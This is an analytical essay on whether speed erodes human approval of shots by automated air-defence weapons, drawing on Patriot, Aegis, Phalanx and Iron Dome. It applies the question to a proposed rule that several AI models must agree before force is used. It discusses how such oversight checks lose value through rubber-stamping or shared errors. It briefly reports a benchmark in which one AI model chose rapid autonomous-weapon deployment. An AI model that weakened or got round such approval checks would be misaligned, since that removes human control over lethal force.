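# Human Approval, Speed and Autonomous Weapons: What the Loop Debates Suggest About Requiring AI Models to Agree

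## Approval, veto and the time available in an engagement

Armed forces, lawyers and campaigners have argued for decades over whether a person must approve each shot that an automated weapon fires. An autonomous weapon, as Americans usually define it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down missiles approaching their ships. The main reason officers give for letting them fire without approval is that a missile may arrive before a person has read the screen and pressed a button. Critics reply that someone with no time to judge has no real control. The dispute appears in US policy, above all the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and in United Nations talks on how far people must control the use of force.

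One possible restraint on AI models is a rule that several independent models must agree before force is used. Militaries have often argued that waiting for a person takes too long. Whether the same argument would weaken this rule depends on what takes too long, and for whom.

### The steps of an engagement

Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, groups a warship's air defence equipment under the verbs "detect", "control" and "engage". These cover six steps, in which the defender detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, fires, and intercepts it. Other military writers divide the same sequence differently. For example, *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* uses "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess".

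Detection occurs when a radar or another sensor registers a signal that may come from a threat. Software then links successive measurements that seem to come from one object and computes its position and velocity, producing a record called a track. Even a very accurate track can belong to an airliner or a piece of debris, so the object must also be identified, which usually takes extra radar time. To decide how to respond, the ship's system compares the track with what Bath calls doctrine, a set of rules that fix in advance how the system responds to sensor data. A person or a machine must also choose a weapon that can reach the target. Firing takes a moment too, because the ship has to initialise the missile in its launcher, and the missile must then fly to the point of interception.

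A person can be involved in almost any of these steps. A US naval teaching text opens, in the chapter *Introduction*, with a scenario in which an officer is involved in several. The officer, on a cruiser, watches a single aircraft approach over some minutes. When the aircraft's radar switches from searching to following one target, the officer judges that this shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement and selects a missile. A computer predicts the intercept point, and the officer releases the weapon.

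Operators of Aegis, the US Navy's integrated air-defence system, can instead write "if-then" statements. *A Primer on Naval Theater Air Defense* (Maiorano, Carr and Bender, 1996) describes these as tying a track's speed, altitude, range and friend-or-foe response to an automatic or semi-automatic action. The operators exercise their judgment when they write the statement, perhaps long before any missile appears. Much of the debate is about whether that counts as human control of the eventual shot.

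### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known vocabulary comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
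- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

A person in the loop approves an attack, while a person on the loop can veto it. In both cases, the operator can have the same track on the same screen and the same few seconds to think. But if the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one subject only to a veto shoots. Suppose an officer runs out of time before working out whether a track is a missile or an airliner. If the weapon needs approval, it doesn't fire, which spares the track if it is an airliner but may lose the ship if it is a missile. Under a veto, the weapon fires, which may save the ship from a missile but may also destroy an airliner. Overload and a broken data link have the same effect as doubt, so choosing between approval and a veto means choosing which mistake to risk when human attention fails.

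Vetoes of this kind exist between people too. Maiorano and colleagues describe "command by negation", in which ships need not wait for permission for each engagement, but an air-defence commander oversees many ships at once and steps in when necessary.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even if a person is nominally on the loop, when the supervision is so limited that the person might as well be absent. Its report quotes the writer Peter Singer on an American gun that protects bases from rockets and mortars, whose operator can nominally veto the machine's decision but has only half a second to do so. An unsigned essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, also argues that a veto will often come too late, and that approval slows the response even when the operator merely accepts the machine's recommendation. But it concludes that militaries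 should concentrate on setting the weapon's parameters well before someone switches it on, an approach it calls "human-starts-the-loop". The essay still considers approval the only acceptable system where speed matters less, as in drone strikes, for which operators have minutes or hours.

The labels also depend on what one counts as part of the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA and argues that the Pentagon should now drop it. In one of the paper's examples, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes switching the system on and steering the car, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The same confusion arises with weapons, since some officer always gives an order at some point. The terms are still usable if the loop means a single engagement, with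 one target and one decision to fire, which is the sense that matters for the argument about speed.

### The time budget

How long a person has is a matter of arithmetic. The time budget is the number of seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. Machines use up some of it, and a person can have the rest:

*time left for a person = distance ÷ closing speed − interceptor flight time − machine processing*

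Closing speed is the rate at which the gap between threat and target shrinks. Distance is measured from where the defender first detects the threat to where the defender needs to intercept it. That point must be some way from the ship, because very short-range intercepts risk damage from debris, as Ousborne (1993) warns in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*.

A ship with a radar antenna 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile skimming the waves at about 4.5 metres when it is roughly 27 km away, because radar cannot detect objects far past the horizon. The missile would then arrive in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres per second.

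For the subtractions, suppose the ship wants to stop the missile at least 5 km away. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) describes a hypothetical air-defence missile with a reaction time of 8 seconds and an average speed of Mach 5, or about 1,700 metres per second near sea level. Assume, generously to the person, that all 8 seconds are machine work.

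| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time over 27 km | 90 s | 30 s |
| Minus the last 5 km | 17 s | 6 s |
| Minus interceptor flight | 3 s | 3 s |
| Minus machine processing | 8 s | 8 s |
| Left for a person | about 62 s | about 13 s |

When the missile is three times as fast, the person has little more than a fifth as much time. Interceptor flight and processing take the same number of seconds in both cases, so they use a larger part of the shorter total. A slower interceptor would leave the person even less time.

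Attackers also reduce the distance at which a ship can see a cruise missile. Ousborne lists two ways of doing this, low flight and small radar signatures, among the trends in cruise missiles. A US Navy research topic that HigherGov reproduces says that, in the extreme case, a low-flying hypersonic missile could hit as little as 10 seconds after it appears over the horizon. The same 8 seconds of processing and 3 seconds of interceptor flight add up to 11, so taking the operator out of the loop would not save the ship.

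Earlier detection of a fast, low-flying missile might leave more time for human approval. According to a Navy award abstract on Inknowvation, an airborne radar could detect such a missile 50 to 60 seconds before impact. *Extending the Horizon*, from the think tank CSIS, states that a sensor 10 feet off the ground can detect a target flying at 300 feet from about 25 nautical miles away, while one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet can detect it from 144. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second would cover those distances in about 50 seconds and almost five minutes, respectively. The time available for approval therefore depends partly on which sensors governments buy.

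### Latency and throughput

"Too slow" can mean that one decision takes too long or that there are too many decisions. Latency is the delay that a single step, such as an approval, adds between detection and firing. Throughput is the number of decisions a person or system can handle in a given period.

An operator who needs 15 seconds to approve a shot has a latency problem against the fast missiles above, which leave only 13 seconds for a decision. The operator will fail every time, even against a single missile. A quicker operator, who needs 10 seconds, can easily decide on any one of the slow missiles within the 62 seconds available. But if ten arrive at once, the operator has time for only six decisions, one after another, and four missiles get none. This is a throughput problem, and an attack that deliberately causes it is called a saturation attack.

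The two problems have different remedies. A second operator does not help the person who needs 15 seconds, but better displays, faster processing or a more distant radar might. Ousborne describes radar upgrades that would cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. In the ten-missile case, a second operator would solve the problem because each operator would need only 50 seconds for five decisions. Letting one approval cover a whole salvo would also solve it. The two problems do overlap. Earlier detection helps with both, and with one operator the sixth missile waits 50 seconds for its turn, so low throughput also adds latency for missiles later in the queue.

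Machines also have both limits. Maiorano and colleagues recount that the Navy judged Aegis separately on reaction time and firepower. Some older launchers could fire only one or two missiles a minute, and a fire-control radar had to follow each missile for its whole flight. Aegis needs to illuminate the target only in the final seconds, so a ship could conduct many more engagements at once. Without that capacity, an operator who approves an engagement instantly may still have to wait for a free radar.

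Public arguments about speed often blur the distinction between how many threats a person can handle and how quickly a person can approve one shot. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) defends the automatic mode of the Phalanx, a US Navy gun, because an operator can turn it on when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. This is a reasonable argument about throughput, but it does not show that a person is too slow to approve a single shot. It also leaves open whether approving a whole salvo at once or using a larger crew would have been enough.

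Delay also costs something well before the budget runs out, because it uses up chances to shoot again. Bath gives a simplified formula for the probability of destroying every missile in a raid:

*P = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N*

Suppose a defence has two layers, each with a 70% chance of killing a given missile. It will stop every missile in a five-missile raid about 62% of the time. If a slow decision lets the raid pass the outer layer untouched, the figure drops to 17%. Officers who resist a few extra seconds of checking are therefore worried about a real loss, even where those seconds were technically available.

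### Required agreement and the claim of erosion

Required agreement is a rule that an action goes ahead only if enough separate AI models agree to it. The number that must agree, such as two of three or all three, is the quorum. The rule is meant to prevent any single model, supplier or insider from directing force alone. The other models would outvote or block a faulty one, and someone who had tampered with one system would have to tamper with others. Nothing fires without a quorum, just as nothing fires under human approval until a person approves. Reaching a quorum takes some of the time available, since even models that run side by side must wait for the slowest one the quorum needs. The rule also assumes that the models fail independently. Bath makes the same assumption about layers of defence, and recommends different technologies in each layer for that reason. If the models share an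 error, they will agree on it, and their agreement will be little evidence that they are right.

The effect of speed on human approval can help us judge whether speed would also erode a rule requiring AI models to agree, but the familiar claim that it eroded human approval needs testing. In 2012 Human Rights Watch warned that people "could start to fade out of the decision-making loop". In a statement the following April, Human Rights Watch (2013) read Directive 3000.09 as requiring, for the time being, a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force. On that reading, every later weapon that fires without approval is a retreat from the requirement. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 update, replies that it contains no such requirement and never uses the words "human in the loop". Horowitz is hardly neutral, having argued for the Pentagon to adopt autonomous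 weapons faster, but the objection challenges the assumption that there was a requirement to erode. Showing erosion would take a weapon or policy that once required approval of each shot and later stopped requiring it. A gun that already had an automatic mode when it entered service would not qualify, because its crew removed no safeguard by switching that mode on.

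## The theory that speed pushes human approval aside

Strategists who expect human approval to disappear usually argue that competition will eliminate it. As weapons get faster, there is less time to respond. A force that waits for a person's approval will fire later than one that does not, and will lose ships or aircraft that it could have saved. Each side can see this, expects its rival to let machines fire without approval, and does the same rather than risk falling behind. In this account, the two sides need to believe only that machines respond faster than people, not that they judge better.

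Altmann and Sauer (2017) develop the argument at length in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a ban. They point out that a remotely piloted drone must wait for its operator's command to arrive over a data link. A drone that attacks on its own avoids that wait, which could be decisive in air combat. They also quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. Work added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

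*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up war and the faster pace makes commanders depend more on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same concern to crises between nuclear powers, where having less time to decide might tempt governments to let AI make launch decisions.

### Delegating because a rival might

Few writers put the argument formally, but *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory problems for testing AI models, includes one version. In it, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, without knowing what a rival will choose. If both states limit the weapons, they keep rough parity and run less risk of accidents. If only one deploys, it gains a decisive edge, but if both deploy, both end up worse off than under limits. This is a prisoner's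 dilemma. Of the two AI models given the problem, Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

The scenario takes the decisive edge for granted, and the argument depends on how large it is. Suppose that delegating costs a side *c* in accidents, wrongful attacks and lost control. The side gains *g* by delegating while its rival still waits for approval, and loses *l* by waiting when its rival has delegated. If *q* is the chance that the rival delegates, the side does better to delegate when

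*(1 − q) × g + q × l > c*

If *g* and *l* are both larger than *c*, delegating is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both sides incur *c* for no relative gain. Suppose instead that *g* is 1, *c* is 4 and *l* is 10. Delegating first would then leave a government worse off, and two governments that trusted each other would both keep human approval. But each would delegate if it thought the chance of the other doing so was above one in three.

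Work's remark fits these numbers better than it fits the prisoner's dilemma, because he described delegation as a response to a rival, not as something Washington wanted anyway. Reassurance could therefore be enough in principle to preserve human approval, but it is hard to give. Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy may amount to a checkbox in the software, so a weapon that needs approval can look identical to one that does not, and a government could change the setting minutes after an inspection. They suggest that weapons keep secure records of the data passing between machine and operator, which a monitoring body could examine after a suspected violation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a related point about hacking operations, where fear of a rival's delegation may spread the practice more than any real improvement in the machines.

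### What militaries risk by delegating

Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" is a standard reference for the theory. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same subject, Horowitz examined how two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the loss of human control, might affect arms races and crises. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) applies the argument to nuclear powers. A government that fears losing a conventional war before it has time to think might plan to launch on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons.

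But Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that governments will behave this way. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. A country confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack has little need to hurry, so its *l*, in the terms above, is small. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, and the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for them. These are only declarations, but in them governments affirm a requirement for human approval even where missiles leave them minutes to decide. Horowitz concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

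A large part of *c* is the danger of a war that neither side chose. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack in a split second, so if one misclassified a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, an exchange of fire could begin before anyone had looked at a screen. They compare this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading that day, but there is no authority above two states that could halt a war between them.

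Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls such conflicts "flash wars". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outpaces human decisions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicts that competition will eventually push people out of the loop, but expects the shift to take decades.

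The danger of runaway escalation also gives commanders a reason to hold back. Altmann and Sauer accept that militaries have an incentive to retain people as a fail-safe, because autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. NTI's *Risky Business*, a seminar summary, records Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at machine speed may lose sooner as well as win sooner. Altmann and Sauer's mechanism also applies only when both sides have autonomous weapons. An article on the Australian defence site The Forge uses empirical cases to study how automated systems contribute to escalation, because a lack of real-world examples had left the risks poorly understood. The theory predicts strong pressures in both directions but not which would win.

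### When waiting for approval pays

A commander with no swarm to worry about still has to decide whether a person's check is worth the delay. Let *p* be the chance that a track is hostile. The commander should keep approval if

*(1 − p) × (false engagements prevented) × (their cost) > p × (extra missed threats) × (their cost)*

The left side is the harm the check avoids when the track is harmless, and the right side is the harm the delay causes when the track is a real threat. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes a similar test, though it does not concern weapons. The test uses the miss and false alarm rates of a person and a machine to choose which should detect faults.

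Suppose, purely for illustration, that shooting at a harmless track and letting a hostile one through are equally bad. Suppose also that human approval prevents 5 wrongful shots for every 100 harmless tracks, but the delay lets through 30 more of every 100 hostile ones.

| Chance that the track is hostile | Harm avoided by the check | Harm caused by the delay | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
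| 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | No |

If shooting down an airliner is as bad as missing a missile, the benefit and harm of human approval balance when *p* is about 14%. If it is ten times as bad, approval does more good than harm until *p* reaches about 63%. More time also raises this threshold. If the two errors are equally bad but earlier detection cuts the extra misses from 30 in 100 to 1 in 100, the threshold is about 83%.

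So the same crew could be right to require approval beside a busy air route in peacetime and to drop it during a raid. Some of the disagreement between officers and campaigners may come from picturing different tracks. But no instrument shows the true value of *p*. A crew that wrongly believes it is under attack will set *p* too high and drop the check when it is most needed.

The human check can also become less valuable as machines improve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same information. An officer might judge a radar track hostile, see that the computer agrees, and count this as a second opinion although the computer used the same radar. The paper proves that when people make this mistake, an AI above a certain level of ability performs better alone than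 a person it advises. If the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is more capable than the person. The model leaves out delay, so this reason to remove the person would hold even with unlimited time.

The inequality also applies to requiring AI models to agree. Models would probably answer faster than a person, so they would cause fewer extra misses. But models that make the same errors would prevent few false engagements, so the rule would be hard to justify even if it added little delay.

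### How overloaded people cope

Approval can lose its value while the rule requiring it stays in force. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue this in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The essay seems to date from 2024, judging by its references, although its web page is now dated September 2026. Its title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind and start hiding them in their mouths and hats. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up.

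Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a war with masses of sensors and drones. The machine's recommendations arrive faster than officers can judge them, a queue forms, and each late decision makes the next recommendation more out of date. Help is scarce because everyone else is busy too, and military culture discourages giving up, so the officers improvise. They may approve many recommendations at once or accept whatever the machine suggests. They may also change its settings without permission, for instance by hiding detail or letting it handle more cases alone. Hill and Gerras argue that an officer who bundles approvals only supervises the machine, even if the military still says a human is in the loop.

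The control lost by approving targets in bundles depends on what each bundle contains. One approval can reasonably cover ten missiles in a single raid, but not ten tracks that may include an airliner. The essay also offers thin evidence for Hill and Gerras's conclusion that lethal AI without human intervention is probably inevitable. Besides the television comedy, the evidence is mainly remarks by users of Lavender, an Israeli system for choosing bombing targets. Those users were under pressure from the number of targets, not from an approaching missile. A commander running a bombing campaign can approve fewer targets or assign more staff, which a crew under missile attack cannot do.

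The pattern they describe also appears outside armies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume grows. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, says the same happens to people who hold only a veto. If these accounts are right, approval could erode without any change of policy, and a study of official rules alone would miss it.

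### Judging before the shooting starts

If people judge badly under pressure, they could make the important decisions earlier. This is the argument for "human-starts-the-loop", the approach the American strategist T. X. Hammes describes in the essay on The Cove, which also appeared in The National Interest as *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018). His simplest example is an anti-tank mine whose designers set the trigger weight so high that only a heavy vehicle will detonate it. A modern sea mine can wait for the sound, magnetism and pressure of a particular type of ship.

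The right limits depend on the place and the enemy, so Hammes would have a warship in the Persian Gulf use different limits from one far out in the Pacific. Crews would test the limits in simulations and exercises, and revise them with experience. They would also need training in when to switch a weapon into and out of its autonomous mode. In terms of the rule above, the crew estimates *p* for a whole class of tracks before any of them appears.

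Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* gives a psychological defence of deciding early. Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on reason. In one experiment Heller cites, trained naval officers assessed the threat from aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They gave more weight to evidence for their final conclusions than to evidence against them, and neglected both how common real threats were and how reliable each source was. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Neglecting how common threats are is a particular problem for human approval, because estimating *p* requires that information. Each scenario lasted 18 minutes, so more time alone would probably not have corrected that neglect.

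Heller therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose lawful targets in advance and confirm that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could. They would have time to think, away from the noise and fear of combat.

But officers who set the limits in advance cannot know that an airliner will later stray from its route. Heller concedes that some situations, such as children pointing toy guns at a soldier, call for human understanding, and replies that a frightened, exhausted soldier may well get those wrong too. That shows that people are unreliable, but not that a machine would do better in the same case. Heller mostly expects that of future weapons. Militaries can also set limits beforehand and still require human approval whenever there is time for it.

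### Ample time and faster rivals

The theory is most convincing where waiting for human approval means losing the ship. Many uses of force are less urgent, including the drone strikes for which Hammes would keep approval. Altmann and Sauer also expect people to keep a role wherever a few seconds of communication delay and a few minutes of thought would not lead to defeat. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* finds that although individual steps in a cyber operation can be extremely fast, the whole operation is often slow because people and bureaucracies have to work out what they want. Delegating everything to superhuman machines might not remove that delay, since someone would still have to find out what everyone with a stake in the result wants.

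The pressure remains even when there is ample time to decide, because a force can lose by being slower than its opponent. Two artillery units might spot each other at the same moment, when one needs four minutes to fire and the other needs six, including two for approval. Neither crew is short of time to think, but the slower one is hit first. If it drops approval, it can fire as quickly as its opponent, which then has a reason to cut its own firing time. CNAS's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes the same advantage for a soldier who draws a split second faster. A defence that can reliably stop a missile gains little from being faster still, but there is no such limit when two armies compete to be faster than each other.

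Political leaders can feel this pressure even when they keep the final decision. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that AI changes the conditions in which they exercise authority, by filtering huge amounts of data and quickly producing recommendations ranked by confidence.

A force can gain relative speed without cutting human approval, though. The slower artillery unit could save its two minutes with better communications, or hide so well that its opponent needs longer to find it. In some operations, approval may take only a small part of the total time. Horowitz points out that an attacker who finds a mobile missile launcher must still send its location to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive, by which time the launcher may have moved. There would be less pressure to drop a rule requiring AI models to agree if it added one second to a six-minute sequence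 than if it added one second to a ten-second sequence.

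## Automatic modes in fielded air defences

If speed erodes human approval anywhere, it should do so in air defence, where crews under missile attack have the best reason to drop it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. Many of these systems have an automatic mode, in which the weapon selects and engages targets that meet preset criteria, without a human approving each shot. Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome differ in whether crews ever had to approve each shot, and in whether that requirement lasted.

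### Phalanx

The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that serves as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a sales brochure, advertises that the gun can find a target, assess whether it is a threat, shoot at it and check for a kill without human help. The computer does all of this in automatic mode, but in manual mode it only recommends fire and the operator shoots. The crew controls the gun from a local panel or one in the ship's combat information centre, and a manual override lets the operator break off an engagement. The operator has to be quick, because at 4,500 rounds a minute the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. Who may order the automatic mode, and when, depends on each navy's rules of engagement, which governments rarely publish in full.

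The US Navy wanted faster defences after Soviet-made missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. According to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, General Dynamics started from an Army anti-aircraft gun and set out to build an automated version for ships, which became Phalanx. The Navy installed a prototype on a ship in 1973, and the gun entered service in 1980. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes this class of weapon as created for automated responses faster than humans can react. Automation was therefore the purpose of Phalanx from the start, rather than a later change that took approval away from its crews.

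Navies can require human approval for a weapon that works without it. In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that the Phalanx gun was one of the few systems that acquired their own targets, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Bode and Watts quote his answer, which could mean either that someone approves each engagement or only that someone orders the gun into automatic mode.

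### Aegis

Aegis gives its crew many more choices through if-then statements that the Navy calls doctrine. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes Aegis as having a "fully automatic reaction" to intense air attack, but the crew decides how much of the automation to use. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes four settings, which he watched sailors demonstrate in a simulator.

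| Setting | What Aegis does | What a person does | Time to launch in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Works out how to hit it, then fires | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides whether to fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the shot | Takes a positive action to fire | No figure given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Can intervene to stop it | A few seconds |

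A captain can mix these settings. One statement might put cruise missiles under Auto-Special while another keeps aircraft under Auto SM, so that a person must still approve firing on the tracks most likely to have people aboard. Officers and senior sailors begin writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests whether anything in the area would cause the doctrine to fire in peacetime. The test is safe because a hardware key cuts the voltage to the weapons. Only the captain can activate doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

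In the demonstration, the officer with the key kept the weapons disabled until the simulated threat appeared, even in Auto-Special. The officer then enabled them, Aegis fired, and the officer disabled them again. Turning the key after seeing the threat is hard to distinguish from approving the shot. Against a stream of missiles, though, the key would have to stay on, and the crew could only veto shots. In a final run, the sailors destroyed their own missile in flight, which gave them another chance to correct a mistake. A simulation staged for a visitor cannot show how a tired crew would behave in combat.

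Scharre's guide was Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage* and was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no doctrine active. Galluch considered manual control good enough for one or two missiles, since a crew can launch in seconds. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters and fending off small boats when a group of cruise missiles arrives. This limit on how much a crew can handle at once supports suspending human approval during a saturation attack, but not abolishing it.

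It is less clear when the Navy added each setting. Bode and Watts think the ballistic-missile capability Aegis gained in 2005 probably required more automation. But Galluch describes approval as still the normal practice decades after Aegis entered service, and Auto-Special as an exception that the captain could switch on and off.

### Patriot

Of the four, the US Army's Patriot provides the best evidence for erosion. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

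Patriot had both modes when the Army fielded it in January 1984. An engineer at the contractor told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost full automation made sense for Safeguard, because few harmless objects would be in the way and the alternative was a nuclear explosion. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. In early studies, Hawley found its software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and the Army's first guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

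In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. They did so because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to direct in semi-automatic mode, a reason Hawley accepts. But the Army came out of the war overconfident, and it continued to rely on the automatic mode while reducing crews' training and experience. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units running in automatic mode shot down two allied aircraft.

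The Army had told crews to keep human approval for conventional threats such as aircraft. It dropped that guidance because of speed, after giving Patriot ballistic missiles as a new kind of target. Nobody had found that operators had become too slow against aircraft. An exception that was reasonable for Scuds became the usual setting, even in skies where it wasn't justified. Patriot's design made this easier. Hawley calls the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence it, and Scharre notes that designers had written its rules years beforehand. An Aegis captain, by contrast, could have made an exception for ballistic missiles alone.

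After the first shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before Patriot fired. After the second, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew the units' authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was a stricter form of the human approval that the military had earlier let lapse, and similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Air Force had accepted a delay that Hawley says is often too long for ballistic missiles. In 2003 the delay did little harm, because Iraq fired no more of them at targets that Patriot had to defend.

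### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011, and its operators describe approving each interception. The battle-management software predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those that threaten nothing. For each of the others, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, it compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, allowing for preset limits such as no-fire zones. It then proposes the best one to the operator. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today about deciding "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, and the magazine reports that a soldier presses the firing switch. Ynetnews profiles officers who have only seconds to approve launches of Iron Dome, Patriot and Arrow.

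No precise public figure exists for how many seconds the operator has to respond. DW reports that Israelis may have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter, depending on how far they live from Gaza. The operator must have less time, because the interceptor needs time to reach the rocket.

Iron Dome has kept human approval even though rockets arrive quickly and in large numbers, contrary to what the theory that speed eliminates approval would predict. Approval seems to have survived because the software leaves the operator so little to do. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortars during the 2014 war, and Israel judged about 800 to be threatening and tried to intercept them. Operators therefore had to decide whether to fire at fewer than one in five of the projectiles. Sorting them is also a decision about lives, because a rocket that the software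 wrongly classifies as harmless may hit a house without an operator having had the chance to approve an interception.

It is unclear whether Iron Dome can also fire without the switch. Bode and Watts quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, as saying that Iron Dome and Phalanx offer "an opportunity for a human override". That wording suggests that the systems fire unless a human stops them. But if the operators' accounts are complete, Iron Dome has always required human approval.

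### A survey of 28 systems

To look for a wider pattern, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons such as Phalanx, 11 systems that defend a larger area and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. They traced each system's upgrades and looked for its response time and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. They also studied how people and machines interacted in failures involving Aegis, Patriot and two Russian-made systems, Buk and Tor.

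They conclude that operators have moved "from active control to passive supervision". Each upgrade automates another task, until operators have little to do, yet they must still understand a complicated system well enough to catch its mistakes. They also argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that such a role is acceptable, before diplomats have agreed what human control should mean.

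Bode and Watts cite a reported response time of about six seconds for several close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper, the French Crotale and the Russian Pantsir. For Russia's longer-range S-400, which can engage up to 36 targets at once, it is 9 to 10 seconds. They define response time as the interval from detection to engagement in automatic mode, so it measures how fast the machine can be, not how long the crew has. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate in so short a time, but a gun that can respond in six seconds might face a missile that its ship has tracked for a minute.

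How one classifies approval also affects whether the catalogue shows erosion. Bode and Watts place an operator who must approve a target chosen by the machine "on the loop", whereas *Losing Humanity* would put that operator in the loop. Bode and Watts reply that at machine speed, approval becomes a veto in practice. This is persuasive if operators accept whatever appears on the screen, but it is wrong about an operator who freezes, because a weapon that needs approval then holds its fire.

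Air defence operators do less by hand than they once did, but much of that change came with new generations of weapons rather than upgrades to existing ones. Gunners in the Second World War aimed by hand at aircraft they could see, even when a gunsight corrected their aim, and no Phalanx operator does that. Upgrades can also help operators identify targets. The makers of Crotale added an infrared camera that lets an operator see whether a radar dot is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

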